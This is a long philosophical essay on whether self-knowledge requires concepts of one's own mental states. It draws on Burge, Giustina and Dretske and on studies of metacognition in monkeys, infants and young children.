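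Burge uses "entitlement" to mean a warrant that doesn't depend on having evidence to offer. One may wonder whether an obligation can supply such a warrant. A referee may be obliged to decide at once whether the ball crossed the line, even if he didn't have a good view of it. Burge can answer that his point concerns the whole practice of critical reasoning. People can be wrong about a particular attitude, as a referee can be wrong about a particular goal, but if they had no entitlement to any judgements about their attitudes, it would make no sense to hold them to the norms of critical reasoning.

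He also argues that behaviour would be the wrong basis for these judgements. Parrott illustrates this with a man who notices that he keeps checking his locks and glancing over his shoulder, and concludes that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. This evidence shows him what he believes but gives him no reason to think the neighbourhood *is* unsafe. He could decide that there was no such reason and still find himself checking the locks. Ordinarily, a rational person gives up a belief when she finds she has no reason for it. If George always found out what he believed in the way this man did, he could criticise his own beliefs without changing them, just as he can criticise someone else's.

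George could still revise his beliefs by thinking about the world. If he saw that the street was dry, he would stop believing that it was raining, without needing to think about his beliefs. Similarly, a dog stops expecting food when it finds its bowl empty. Burge's argument therefore shows that a person needs self-knowledge to criticise her beliefs as beliefs, but not that every kind of rationality requires it. Quassim Cassam, whom Parrott quotes, thinks that much ordinary reasoning involves no assessment of one's reasons.

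### Beliefs that their owners don't know about

The man who checks his locks has the concept of belief, but he didn't know about one of his beliefs until he noticed his habits. In another case, from Parrott, such a belief outlasts the reasons for it. The neighbourhood was dangerous but has slowly become safe, and when asked, the man says it is safe. Yet he keeps fitting extra locks, and Parrott thinks he may still believe it is unsafe. Thinking about whether the neighbourhood is safe won't reveal this belief to him, because it will only lead him to conclude that he believes it is safe.

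One could say that he no longer has the belief, only the habit. But if even a few such cases are genuine, a person can have the concept of belief and hold a belief without knowing that they hold it. A constitutive account can exclude these cases as failures of rationality. Parrott replies that even people who revise their beliefs rationally can go on believing something long after they stop judging it to be so. He thinks such ignorance is easier to understand if the belief and the knowledge of it are separate states.

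These cases don't show that George is possible, because the man is ignorant of one belief, while George has no direct access to any of his. Any player in a knockout tournament might lose her next match, but it doesn't follow that they might all lose. The cases also don't refute Peacocke's condition, which concerns only what a person consciously judges, because the man doesn't consciously judge that his neighbourhood is unsafe.

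### How much must one understand?

Shoemaker's argument requires George to understand nearly everything an adult understands about belief. He has to see that a belief is correct only if it is true, recognize what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and know when to say "I believe" to be cautious. Even if the argument succeeds, we can conclude little from it about a child who has only begun to grasp the concept.

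Burge requires at least as much, since a critical reasoner must think of beliefs as things that reasons can support or undermine. This is too demanding as a condition on all self-knowledge. A five-year-old who knows that she thinks the ball is in the box may never have thought about what makes a belief reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lucy O'Brien similarly objects that Richard Moran's account requires a grasp of deliberation that ordinary people don't seem to need to say what they believe.

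One of Peacocke's two conditions is easier to meet than the other. A child could find it compelling to move from judging something to labelling it as her own belief before she understood much about belief. Nichols and Stich's "bel" might be enough for Suzy to do this. To meet the other condition, she would have to use the same concept to explain what other people think and do, and psychologists doubt that a three-year-old can do this with beliefs. If Barnett is right, even the richest concept of belief doesn't guarantee knowledge of one's own beliefs, because George could understand belief as well as anyone and still be wrong about his own.

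## Can one know an experience without applying a concept to it?

George, if he is possible, has the concept of belief but no direct knowledge of his own beliefs. The opposite case would be a creature that knows its own mental states without having concepts of them. Beliefs are poor candidates for such knowledge, because it is hard to say what a creature would attend to in a belief apart from its content. Pains, tastes and moods are better candidates, since each of them feels like something.

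### Russell's two kinds of knowledge

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge of truths from knowledge of things. Knowing a truth means knowing that something is so, which involves making a judgement. A person can know a thing by description, as someone can know of the tallest man in Norway without having met him, but this requires knowing some truths, such as that one man there is taller than the rest. She can also know a thing by acquaintance, which means being directly aware of it, without inference and without knowing any truth about it.

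Russell's example is the colour someone sees when she looks at a table. She may later learn that it is crimson or bright. But as Giustina explains in *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, Russell thought that learning these truths would not make her any better acquainted with the colour itself.

Recent defenders of acquaintance mostly apply the idea to conscious experiences, and few follow Russell in thinking that acquaintance is already knowledge. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) looks for introspective knowledge in certain judgements about experience, in which the experience itself is part of the person's grasp of it. Giustina quotes another passage in which Gertler says that knowing an object seems to require thinking about it, and therefore some way of thinking of it. Giustina calls this the causal view, because on this view acquaintance only helps to produce the knowledge.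 She defends Russell's position, which she calls the constitutive view, that being acquainted with an experience is a way of knowing it.

### A first taste of papaya

Giustina, in *Introspection Without Judgment*, imagines a blindfolded woman eating papaya for the first time. She can attend to the taste, but she can't recognize it as the taste of papaya. She can still classify it as sweet or fruity, so Giustina changes the example so that the woman has never tasted anything, because her taste buds have only just started to work. She could perhaps classify the experience as not a visual one, but she doesn't have to do this to attend to it, just as someone can attend to a headache without classifying it as not an itch.

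Giustina calls attending to an experience in this way primitive introspection. Her main argument that it exists concerns how people acquire concepts of experiences:

1. People acquire almost all their basic concepts of experiences, and are not born with them.
2. They acquire most of these concepts by introspecting the experiences in question.
3. If introspection always required concepts, nobody could acquire a basic concept in this way.
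4. So some introspection does not require concepts.

A basic concept is one that people don't form by combining other concepts, whereas they might form the concept of excruciating pain that way. The concept of pain is basic, so someone who lacks it can't get it by introspecting her pain through other concepts and combining those.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. A philosopher who thinks people learn about their experiences by attending to the world could say that people get the concept of experiencing red from looking at red things. Giustina admits that this might work for perception, but she doesn't think it works for moods. Someone in a dark room, perceiving no object, could learn what depression is like by attending to how she felt.

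Just having the experience, without introspecting it, could also be enough. Giustina replies that if it were, anyone who drank enough different wines would become an expert taster. This shows that the learner has to pay attention, but not that she has to attend to her experience, since a beginner on a tasting course may well be attending to the wine.

The argument seems sound for pains and moods, but it shows less than Russell claimed. People learn most basic concepts from examples, and they must be aware of the examples before they have the concept. A child sees birds before she has the concept of a bird, and Dretske concluded from this that seeing does not by itself amount to knowing. If awareness of pain likewise comes before the concept of pain, we still need a reason to call that awareness knowledge.

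### Is attending to a pain a way of knowing it?

Giustina bases her argument on people who have never felt pain because of a rare condition called congenital analgesia. You could tell such a person that pain is unpleasant, that injuries cause it and that it makes people cry out. But Giustina argues that he couldn't learn what pain feels like from any description. If he then felt pain for the first time, he would gain something that nobody could have told him. She thinks the best explanation is that acquaintance with pain is itself a kind of knowledge.

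She uses Dretske's distinction between analog and digital coding to explain what he would gain. A description of pain is like a text message saying that someone has smashed your window, while acquaintance with pain is like a photograph of the damage, because it provides detail that concepts leave out.

On the causal view, the man gains knowledge of a new truth, roughly that pain is like *this*. He couldn't have thought it before because he lacked the necessary concept. David Chalmers has proposed that people can form such concepts by attending to an experience, which then becomes part of the concept's content. Giustina answers that the concept can get its content only from information the man already has from attending to his pain. So by the time he forms the concept, he already has what he used to lack. She also imagines conscious creatures that can attend to their experiences but can't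 think that anything is so. A creature that has felt pain would still differ from one that hasn't, and the difference couldn't be knowledge of a further truth.

This shows that the man has information before he has the concept. But Dretske would deny that having the information is enough for knowledge, just as it wasn't enough for the person who saw 28 people without counting them.

Another problem is that knowing what pain is like outlasts acquaintance with it. Suppose the man's pain lasts a minute. A week later he still knows what pain is like, even while he is asleep, but he is no longer acquainted with any pain. Giustina suggests that remembering a pain involves reproducing something of how it felt. That may be true when he deliberately recalls it, but he isn't doing so in his sleep. He has more likely kept an ability to recognize pain if he feels it again, and by Giustina's own definition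 this ability is a large part of having the concept. So his knowledge during that minute could have been acquaintance, but acquaintance can't be all that separates him a week later from someone who has never been in pain.

### Dretske's chicken

Dretske's argument in "The Epistemology of Pain" seems to count against Giustina. In Dretske's example, a chicken feels its pain, and so is aware of it, but lacks the concept it would need to know that it is in pain.

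Shoemaker argued that a creature in pain wants to be rid of it, and so must believe that it is in pain. Dretske thinks this is true of an adult going to the medicine cabinet but not of an animal licking a wound or a baby crying because a pin has pricked it. He also contrasts awareness with memory. He suggests that a woman can't remember her cousin without remembering some fact about him, such as that he wore a baseball cap, whereas a chicken can be aware of a rock without knowing any fact about it.

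Giustina can accept all of this. Dretske concludes that the chicken doesn't know *that* it is in pain, whereas she claims only that a creature can know its pain. She might not say that the chicken knows even its pain, because she thinks that acquaintance requires attention and describes introspection as a voluntary act that takes effort. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, say it is unclear whether animals and infants can introspect. If they can't, a baby could feel pain without having any kind of self-knowledge, even on the constitutive view.

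Dretske's essay also leaves open how people manage to think that they are in pain, a question that Giustina's work may help to answer. He tentatively accepts that anyone who understands what awareness is knows when she is aware of something. Perhaps this is because a person must be able to tell when the concept of awareness applies to her in order to count as having it. Dretske finds this plausible but not very informative. We could also say that a person has the concept of being married only if she can't be wrong about whether she is married, but that would only make it harder to explain how anyone comes to think that she is married.

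Giustina would answer that they attend to their pains and form the concept from what they find. But if Dretske is right about protopain, they find only a condition of the body, and nothing about it shows that they are feeling it. They could then form a concept of something wrong with a foot, but not of an experience. Giustina's answer works only if people can be aware of how the pain feels as well as of what is wrong with the foot. That is plausible, but Dretske denies it.

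### Is the dispute only about the word "knowledge"?

Dretske and Giustina disagree partly about facts. Dretske thinks a woman looking at a blue chair is aware of the chair and its colour but not of her experience, whereas Giustina thinks she can attend to the experience too. They agree, however, that a creature can be aware of pain without applying a concept to it, and here they seem to differ mainly over whether to call this awareness knowledge. Giustina says that anyone who reserves the word "knowledge" for knowledge of truths can still ask whether acquaintance by itself improves a person's grasp of her own experience.

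In *Knowledge of things*, Duncan (2018) asks whether awareness does what knowledge does, such as guiding successful action and providing evidence, and denies that this is a question about words. He describes crossing a restaurant, past some chairs, to a friend in a green shirt. He can't name the exact shade of the shirt or say how many chairs he has passed, but he doesn't bump into any. He argues that awareness alone doesn't explain this, since someone in distorting glasses would be just as aware of chairs but would bump into them. He concludes that we must say he knew about the chairs.

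Accurate information seems to explain successful behavior as well as knowledge does. A robot vacuum cleaner that registers the position of every chair leg avoids the legs without knowing anything.

Duncan's point about evidence is stronger. When he says that something smells funny in the kitchen, his evidence is a particular smell. He thinks that evidence consists largely of what people know, so he concludes that he knows the smell. Suppose the woman who tried papaya blindfolded later learns what it was, tastes it again and judges that this is the taste of papaya. If her first, unclassified awareness of the taste helps to justify this judgement, it does something that knowledge typically does, which is a substantive reason to call it knowledge. If it merely caused her to acquire the concept, as a drug might have done, there is little reason to call it knowledge.

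An awareness that classifies nothing could still justify a particular judgement, although one might object that it doesn't count in favour of papaya rather than mango. A photograph doesn't classify anything either, but a photograph of a smashed window is good evidence that someone has smashed it. Only a person who can recognize a smashed window can use that evidence. The taste of papaya could be evidence in the same way, and the woman becomes able to use it when she acquires the concept.

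Dretske comes close to accepting this in his note about warrant, where he says that even animals have the warrant for believing that they are aware of things. If he means it, he and Giustina largely agree about pain. Both would say that awareness provides the warrant and the concept makes the belief possible, and they would differ only about whether warrant without belief counts as knowledge.

### The speckled hen

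An old example, the speckled hen, makes it harder to see how awareness could justify a judgement. Suppose a woman glances at a hen, shuts her eyes and still has a vivid image of it, with 48 speckles. She is aware of the whole image but doesn't know that it has 48 speckles, though she would have known the number at a glance if there had been three. If she guesses 48, she is right but not justified, even though she is aware of what makes her guess true.

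She has the concept of 48, since she understands the number and could count to it, but she has no way of applying it that responds to there being 48 speckles rather than 47. So being aware of an experience and having the right concept are not enough to justify a judgement about it. The person must also be able to recognize the feature in question or work out that it is there.

Duncan accepts the corresponding point about sight. He supposes that there are 48 books in the centre of his view of his office shelves, and says that he knows of those 48 books without knowing that there are 48. Dretske similarly says that the woman who doesn't notice the seventh rock may know, of each rock she sees, that she is aware of it, and still not know how many there are. Unlike Duncan, however, Dretske credits her with beliefs about the rocks, which require the concept of awareness.

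It is harder to say what the woman knows by acquaintance about her image. If one speckle vanished and she noticed nothing, it would be odd to claim that she had known, in any sense, how many there were. Duncan thinks knowledge of things requires some attention, though he admits he doesn't know how much, and Giustina holds that closer attention gives more detailed information. So they could say that the woman knows the image's speckled look but not its number of speckles.

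What a person knows by acquaintance would then depend on which differences she can detect, but she could detect them without concepts. A baby might notice that one taste differs from another without being able to recognize either the next day.

Giustina and Kriegel argue that when people are wrong about their experiences, the error is in how they classify them. In one of their examples, a dentist drills into an anaesthetized tooth, and the patient first takes the sensation for a dull pain and then realizes that it is only pressure, though the sensation need not have changed. In another, someone drinks from an Orangina can that contains chocolate milk and is too surprised to classify the taste at all. If the woman with the image guesses 40, Giustina and Kriegel can likewise say that her mistake is in the guess and not in her awareness of the image.

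They also suggest that such awareness may be infallible. But they get this result by assuming a theory on which an experience is reddish because it represents itself as reddish, so the experience can't fail to match its representation of itself. The kitchen thermometer's pointer can't fail to match what the thermometer represents either. So this kind of infallibility is no reason to call the awareness knowledge.

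### Information about one's own body

José Luis Bermúdez defends another kind of self-awareness without concepts in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998). The paradox is that thinking about oneself seems to require mastering the word "I", while mastering the word seems to require being able to think about oneself. If both were true, no child could learn to do either. Bermúdez answers that children have simpler forms of self-consciousness, with nonconceptual content, before they learn the word.

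He finds one in vision, following the psychologist James Gibson. As someone walks across a field, the scene appears to spread outwards from the point she is heading for, so she can see which way she is going. Another is proprioception, the sense of one's posture, balance and limb position. A baby reaching for a rattle has to use information about where its arm is.

Perceivers don't have to infer that this information is about them. A toddler who ducks under a table doesn't have to work out whose head is in danger, whereas the woman who found the diary page had to work out whose it was. If Bermúdez is right, a creature can represent its own condition as its own without having a concept of itself.

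Dretske discusses Gibson's idea in his essay on zombies. He grants that people can see where they are going without seeing themselves, and that proprioception informs them about balance, fatigue and temperature. But Dretske says all of this is information about the body, which he calls "the vehicle of consciousness", and not about its being conscious. Zombies also lose their balance, and their muscles tire too.

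One could reply that vision also gives people a point of view, which zombies don't have. From where the walker stands, she sees the front of a barn and not the back. Dretske answers that she doesn't see the boundary between what she sees and what she doesn't. Similarly, people feel what they touch but not the boundary between it and everything else. Information about which surfaces are visible from a place also isn't information that anyone sees them, since a camera there could record the same surfaces.

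The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about proprioception. Judging that one has the feeling of crossed arms is introspection, but judging that one's arms are crossed is not. Proprioception could give a baby the information it would need to judge that its arms are crossed without the baby learning that it has any feelings.

Bermúdez accepts that vision and proprioception make a creature aware of a bodily self, not of a mind. He explains separately how infants become aware of themselves as having mental states. That account starts with the way infants share attention with adults from about nine months, for example by looking from a toy to a parent's face and back. His work therefore gives us reason to think that a creature can represent itself without the concept "I", but not that it can learn about its own experiences or beliefs through vision or proprioception.

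## What do animals and young children know about their own knowledge?

A baby that senses where its arm is has information about its body, not its mind. Memory is a better test case for self-knowledge without concepts, because whether a monkey remembers a picture is a fact about the monkey's mind. Psychologists can study whether the monkey monitors its memory by letting it skip a memory test and recording when it does. They call the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes metacognition, whether or not the monitoring involves a concept of memory or knowledge.

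### Monkeys that can decline a test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two monkeys a task with three steps:

1. A picture, the sample, appears on a screen and then disappears.
2. After a delay, the monkey can take a memory test or decline it. It has this choice on two-thirds of the trials, and on the rest it has to take the test.
3. In the test, the monkey has to pick out the sample from several pictures. If it succeeds, it gets a favourite food. If it declined the test, it gets a food it likes less, but it gets it for certain.

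The compulsory tests show how good the monkey's memory is overall. Suppose it remembers half the samples and guesses among four pictures when it has forgotten. It will get 62.5% of the compulsory tests right. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it chooses to take. If it declines at random, its accuracy will stay at 62.5%.

Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the memory tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take. When he showed them no sample, leaving nothing to remember, they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that also describes Hampton's experiment, the monkeys' accuracy stayed high even after long delays when they could decline.

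Eight years later, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton asked what such results prove. He distinguishes private from public ways of judging what one knows, and counts only the private ones as introspection. A psychologist who wonders whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to try to recall it, and nobody else can do that for her. But if a friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, she can judge from her training and what six-year-olds are like, and the friend could judge equally well from the same facts. Since animals can't describe what they are doing, Hampton thinks we can show that they introspect only by ruling out public explanations.

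One public explanation is that the animal has learned which tasks go badly. In the earliest experiment of this kind, from 1995, a dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and get an easy one instead. It mostly skipped trials with tones just below 2100 Hz, which were the hardest. But it may have learned that tones in that range rarely brought a reward. Hampton suggests moving the task up to around 3100 Hz. A dolphin that monitored its uncertainty should immediately skip the new hard trials, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to learn again which ones to skip.

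An animal could also observe its own behaviour. Monkeys that don't know the answer often look back and forth before choosing, and they tend to answer more slowly when they are wrong. In an experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys answered a question and then bet a large or small number of tokens on being right, before they learned the result. They bet more after correct answers. But they had also taken longer over the answers on which they bet little, so they could have been using their slowness as a sign that they were wrong, as any observer could.

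Finally, the two responses may compete. Researchers have hidden food in one of several opaque tubes and let apes and monkeys look down the tubes before choosing. Rhesus monkeys mostly looked if they hadn't seen where the food went, and chose at once if they had. They may have known when they were ignorant. Or a monkey that knows where the food is may have such a strong urge to grab it that it does nothing else, while one without that urge is free to look around.

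Hampton's own experiment is hard to explain in these other ways. The monkeys saw new pictures every day and responded sensibly the first time they met trials without a sample, so they can't have learned which pictures to avoid. They had to decide whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared, so they had no pictures to hesitate over and no possible answer competing with the option to decline. A monkey might still recognise from its posture or level of arousal whether it has been attentive. In 2009 Hampton accepted introspection only tentatively, as the most likely remaining explanation. Hampton (2019) is more confident that some of what monkeys do is introspective.

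### Later work on monkeys

The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* lists several later studies in which monkeys declined more tests after long delays or when there was no sample. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) extended the finding to six monkeys and several new versions of the task.

Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, gave monkeys a harder memory test. The monkeys saw five pictures in a row, then were shown two of them and had to touch the one that had come first. They made more mistakes when the two had appeared close together in the list, and they were more likely to avoid those tests. Nothing in a pair of pictures shows how far apart they were in the list, so the monkeys must have been responding to something about their memory.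 But they could see the two pictures when they chose whether to avoid the test, so by the standard of Hampton's earlier review, competition between responses could explain the result.

A more informative study is Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019), *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. The monkeys could decline a memory test in one experiment and look at the sample again in another. They had this option either before the test pictures appeared or only once the pictures were on the screen. It improved their accuracy in both cases, but more when they could see the pictures. Brown and colleagues suggest that monkeys who could see the pictures used both what they were keeping in mind and how familiar the pictures looked. Competition between responses may explain some of the extra benefit, but not the benefit of having the option before the pictures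 appeared.

All these monkeys had a lot of training. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos instead tested 120 semiwild rhesus monkeys. They put food in one of two tubes that formed a V and let half the monkeys watch. The monkeys that hadn't watched were more likely to go to the point of the V, where they could look into both tubes. This makes a learned trick a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out competition between responses.

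### Infants who can ask for help

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, adapted the method for 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes while the infant watched, and then hid the boxes behind a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. When the boxes reappeared, the infant pointed to one, and the experimenter pushed it forward. On other trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. Each infant had up to eight trials of the first kind and two of the second.

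Half the infants had learned beforehand that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The other infants were a control group whose parents did not respond. Only pointing counted towards accuracy, so asking for help was neither right nor wrong.

Infants who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% in the control group. They made fewer errors but did not give more correct answers. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask never did, and they also scored 56%, while those who asked scored 72%. Infants asked more often on impossible trials than on possible ones and, within the possible trials, more often after longer delays. The result was similar when the impossible trials were excluded, with accuracy at 69% for infants who could ask and 57% for the control group.

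Goupil and colleagues reject the suggestion that infants had learned which trials brought no toy, because each infant had at most two trials at any level of difficulty and requests for help did not increase during the session. The infants also did not simply turn to a parent whenever no answer came to mind. Some infants in the control group looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones.

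The difference in accuracy is larger than asking for help should produce. Infants in the experimental group asked about 1.4 times each, so suppose they asked on 16 of every 100 trials. Without help, they would have been right on 56 of the 100, like the control group. An infant who has forgotten and guesses between two boxes is right half the time. If the infants asked only when they would otherwise have guessed, their 16 requests would have replaced 8 correct answers and 8 errors. They would then have been right on 48 of the other 84 trials, or 57%, not the observed 66%.

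Infants who forget where the toy is may tend to point to the wrong box, for instance because the last toy was there, rather than guess. Asking for help would then mainly prevent errors. Chance may also have enlarged the difference, which has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Or having a helpful parent may have made the infants try harder. Goupil and colleagues reject this last explanation because infants who could ask did not give more correct answers. But if asking for help replaces some lucky guesses, extra effort could have made up for the loss and kept the number of correct answers constant.

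The effect of delay is better evidence that infants respond to how well they remember, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. But the effect is modest and comes from only 21 infants. The analysis excluded another 51 who took part, 21 of them because they never learned to point at the boxes.

Younger infants also seem to turn to people who can help. In *I don't know but I know who to ask* (Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, 2020), thirty 12-month-olds heard a new word and could not tell which of two new objects it meant. They looked more at an adult who had been naming things than at an equally friendly one who had not.

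### What are they responding to?

If these monkeys and infants do use a private signal, the simplest description of Hampton's monkey is that it declines the test because it thinks, in effect, "I don't remember the picture". It would then be representing its memory as a memory, and it should be able to use the same thought for other purposes. For example, it might distinguish having forgotten a picture from never having seen one, or avoid relying on another monkey that had not seen the sample. None of the experiments on declining tests shows that monkeys can use the thought in these ways.

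Peter Carruthers, who also denies that people have direct access to their own beliefs, thinks no such thought is needed. On his view, the monkey's decision depends on how strongly it expects and wants each outcome, and these expectations are about food rather than memory. Suppose the favourite food is worth 10 to the monkey and the other food 6. If the monkey has the sample in mind, it may be 90% confident of getting the favourite food, which makes the test worth 9, so it takes the test. If it has nothing in mind, its confidence may fall to 25%, which makes the test worth only 2.5, so it declines.

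Carruthers allows that the monkey may also feel uncertain. He thinks this feeling is something like anxiety about the options, which the monkey relieves by choosing the safe one. A woman with poor balance may feel nervous on a ladder because of her balance, even though she is thinking only about the drop. Similarly, a weak memory can make a monkey feel uneasy about a test even if the monkey doesn't represent its memory at all. If Carruthers is right, a monkey should treat a picture it has forgotten much as it treats any other gamble with the same odds.

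The French philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees that the monkey has no thoughts about memories, but she thinks its feeling is about its own mental activity and evaluates how well that activity is going, for instance whether the monkey is likely to succeed in remembering. On her view, the format of this evaluation is nonconceptual. She compares it to sentences such as "It's raining", which report a feature of the here and now without attributing it to any particular thing. The monkey's feeling would register something like "poor chance of success here, this much", without attributing a memory to anyone, and would be closely tied to what the monkey is about to do.

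On Proust's account, such feelings depend on cues like how quickly or easily the mind is working, so they should mislead the monkey when those cues are misleading. The monkey also shouldn't be able to use them to judge what another monkey remembers, or how well it had itself remembered something yesterday.

Monkeys do make the first kind of mistake. Beran and Friedlein, in *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, report that in experiments by Ferrigno and colleagues (2017), rhesus monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, although they did not remember those pictures any better. Proust would expect this, but Carruthers can say that easily seen pictures raise the monkey's expectation of a reward. The mistake also doesn't show that the monkeys lack a concept of memory, since people who have the concept also tend to overestimate how well they will remember what is easy to read.

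The range of species that pass these tests is a problem for more than one view. Goupil and colleagues cite experiments in which bees avoid difficult choices. If this required a concept of one's own knowledge, bees would have that concept, which is hard to believe. But Hampton notes that pigeons have not reliably passed, and pigeons are very good at learning the odds of a reward. If expectations about food were enough to pass, pigeons should do well. Different species may solve these tasks in different ways, as Hampton concludes.

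Hampton's word "introspection" doesn't settle the question either, because it is compatible with all three ways he lists in which a monkey could assess its memory. The monkey could recall the picture and notice how vivid it is, recall the occasion on which it saw the picture, or detect only whether a memory is present, without learning what the memory contains. The third way is private, since it relies on the monkey's own memory and not on anything an observer can see, but it need not involve representing a memory as a memory.

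A monkey with such a signal might still meet an undemanding version of the conceptual requirement. Its decision to decline depends on whether it remembers the sample, regardless of what the sample shows. On Dretske's account of concepts, a structure that responds selectively to remembering, as the imagined rat's structure did to hunger, could be a simple concept of remembering. This would need evidence that the structure does not respond to other states with the same content, such as vividly expecting a picture that has not yet appeared. The experiments were not designed to test this.

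### Shea on prediction errors

The disagreement so far assumes that representing one's own representations is a sophisticated achievement. Nicholas Shea, whose account of information requires only a raised probability, argues that some quite simple brain signals do it. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, takes his example from the neuroscience of learning. Certain cells in the midbrain release dopamine. They fire faster than usual when an animal gets more reward than it expected, and slower when it gets less. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected is the prediction error, and it guides learning by this rule:

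new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose a monkey expects 4 drops of juice from pressing a lever, and the learning rate is 0.5. Three presses might go like this:

| Press | Drops expected | Drops received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 4.25 |

The monkey gets 6 drops of juice on both the first press and the second, but the signal is +2 the first time and +1 the second. Only the monkey's expectation has changed. This expectation is itself a representation, because it is about how much juice the lever gives and can be wrong.

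Shea therefore thinks that the signal is about the content of another representation. On the first press, it represents roughly that the reward exceeded the monkey's expectation by two drops. The brain uses the signal to correct the expectation, which works only if the signal matches the difference between the reward and the expectation. But the signal requires no concept of expecting, and the monkey can't use the signal to think about what it expected yesterday or what another monkey expects. Shea says such signals occur in people, other primates and rodents, and perhaps in insects.

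The example seems to support Shea against the objection that the signal is only about the world, and that +2 means the lever gave two drops more than usual. On that reading, if the lever always gives 6 drops, the signal should have been 0, because the first press gave no more than usual.

The more serious objection is that the signal depends on an expectation without representing it. A heating system set to 20 degrees and registering 17 may compute a difference of 3 and run the boiler accordingly. We can explain what it does without saying that the difference represents the setting or the reading. The prediction error might likewise be just a quantity the brain uses to adjust its expectations. Shea can answer that the signal has the job of matching a certain condition and helps the animal because it matches it, and that other states count as representations for the same reason. But the difference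 computed by the heating system also has a job, and if that is enough for Shea's kind of content, many ordinary machines have such content.

Even if the signal represents an expectation, it doesn't represent that expectation as true or false. Suppose the lever gives 10 drops half the time and none otherwise. An expectation of 5 is correct on average, yet every press produces an error of +5 or −5. The signal is the same whether the monkey's expectation was mistaken or the monkey was just lucky. The signal therefore seems to fall short of metarepresentation in the strict sense, which requires representing a representation as a representation. In a weaker sense that includes prediction errors, metarepresentation is common but is little evidence about whether an animal knows its own mind.

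### What children say about what they thought

Unlike monkeys, children eventually become able to tell us what they think they know. In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington published an experiment with children aged three to five. They showed each child a familiar sweet box and asked what was in it. The child said sweets. The experimenter then opened the box to show that it contained pencils, and asked what the child had thought was inside before seeing them.

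Between half and two-thirds of the three-year-olds said they had thought the box contained pencils. Older children did better. The three-year-olds also tended to say that another child, who had not seen inside, would think the box contained pencils. Children who were right about themselves were more likely to be right about the other child. Gopnik takes this as evidence for her view that people apply a theory of mind to themselves as well as to others.

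To check whether three-year-olds just find it hard to remember how things were before a surprise, Gopnik and Astington showed them a toy house with one object in it, then replaced the object with another. They counted only the children who could say what had been in the house at first. So the children who could not remember an earlier false belief could still remember an earlier state of the world.

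The question they failed was about the past. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape from Metaignorance*, asked children about the present. Ninety-two children aged three to seven had to say whether they knew what was in a box. There were three conditions:

- The child saw which object went into the box.
- The child had no idea what the object could be.
- The child saw two objects, and one of them then went into the box out of sight.

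Even the three-year-olds answered correctly both when they had seen the object go into the box and when they knew nothing about it. But when they had seen two objects and could not tell which one was in the box, only children older than five could reliably say that they didn't know.

The younger children may have used a simpler test than adults do, saying they know whenever an answer comes to mind. They would then be right in both of the easier conditions, because an answer comes to mind if they have just seen two toys and nothing comes to mind if they have seen none. They would be wrong in the harder condition, where a child has to realize that the answer that comes to mind might be wrong.

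### When do children acquire the concept of belief?

If self-knowledge requires a concept of one's mental states, it should appear when children acquire the concept, but psychologists disagree about when that is. *Seeing and Believing* (Hedger, 2018) describes three proposals. One, the traditional view, is that children first understand belief at about four, when they pass the test with Smith and the ball. Another is that infants already understand it, because in a test that requires no speech, 15-month-olds seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) defends a view of this kind.

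Hedger favours an age of about six. He thinks four- and five-year-olds pass the usual test by reasoning that someone who didn't see the ball move doesn't know where it is, and will therefore look in the wrong place. This gives the right answer when there are only two places to look, but these children do badly when there is a third place that plays no part in the story. They also fail tests in which the other person's belief is true. Hedger says these children don't distinguish knowing something from guessing it correctly, which would explain why a child who has seen two toys says she knows which one is in the box.

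Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) point out that the evidence from infants is ambiguous. An infant may look towards the place where someone last saw a toy because she attributes a false belief to him, or because she has learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Helming et al. make a similar point about toddlers' knowledge of themselves, noting that studies show toddlers can recognise that they lack information, but don't show that toddlers have formed a belief and then considered that it might be wrong.

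This limits what the experiment on asking for help can show. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is lacks a belief, and she can respond to that without understanding that beliefs can be false. A concept that covered only her ignorance would be much simpler than the concept of belief, and she might acquire it earlier.

### From acting on uncertainty to reporting it

Twenty-month-olds ask for help more often when they are likely to have forgotten, but it takes them at least another three years to say reliably that they don't know which of two toys is in a box. We would expect this delay if the conceptual requirement is true. Infants would have information about their own uncertainty and use it, but they could not know *that* they were uncertain until they acquired the right concept. According to *Knowing minds* (Kloo, 2020), children might learn to understand their own minds and other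 people's at about the same time because both require seeing that what people know depends on what information has reached them.

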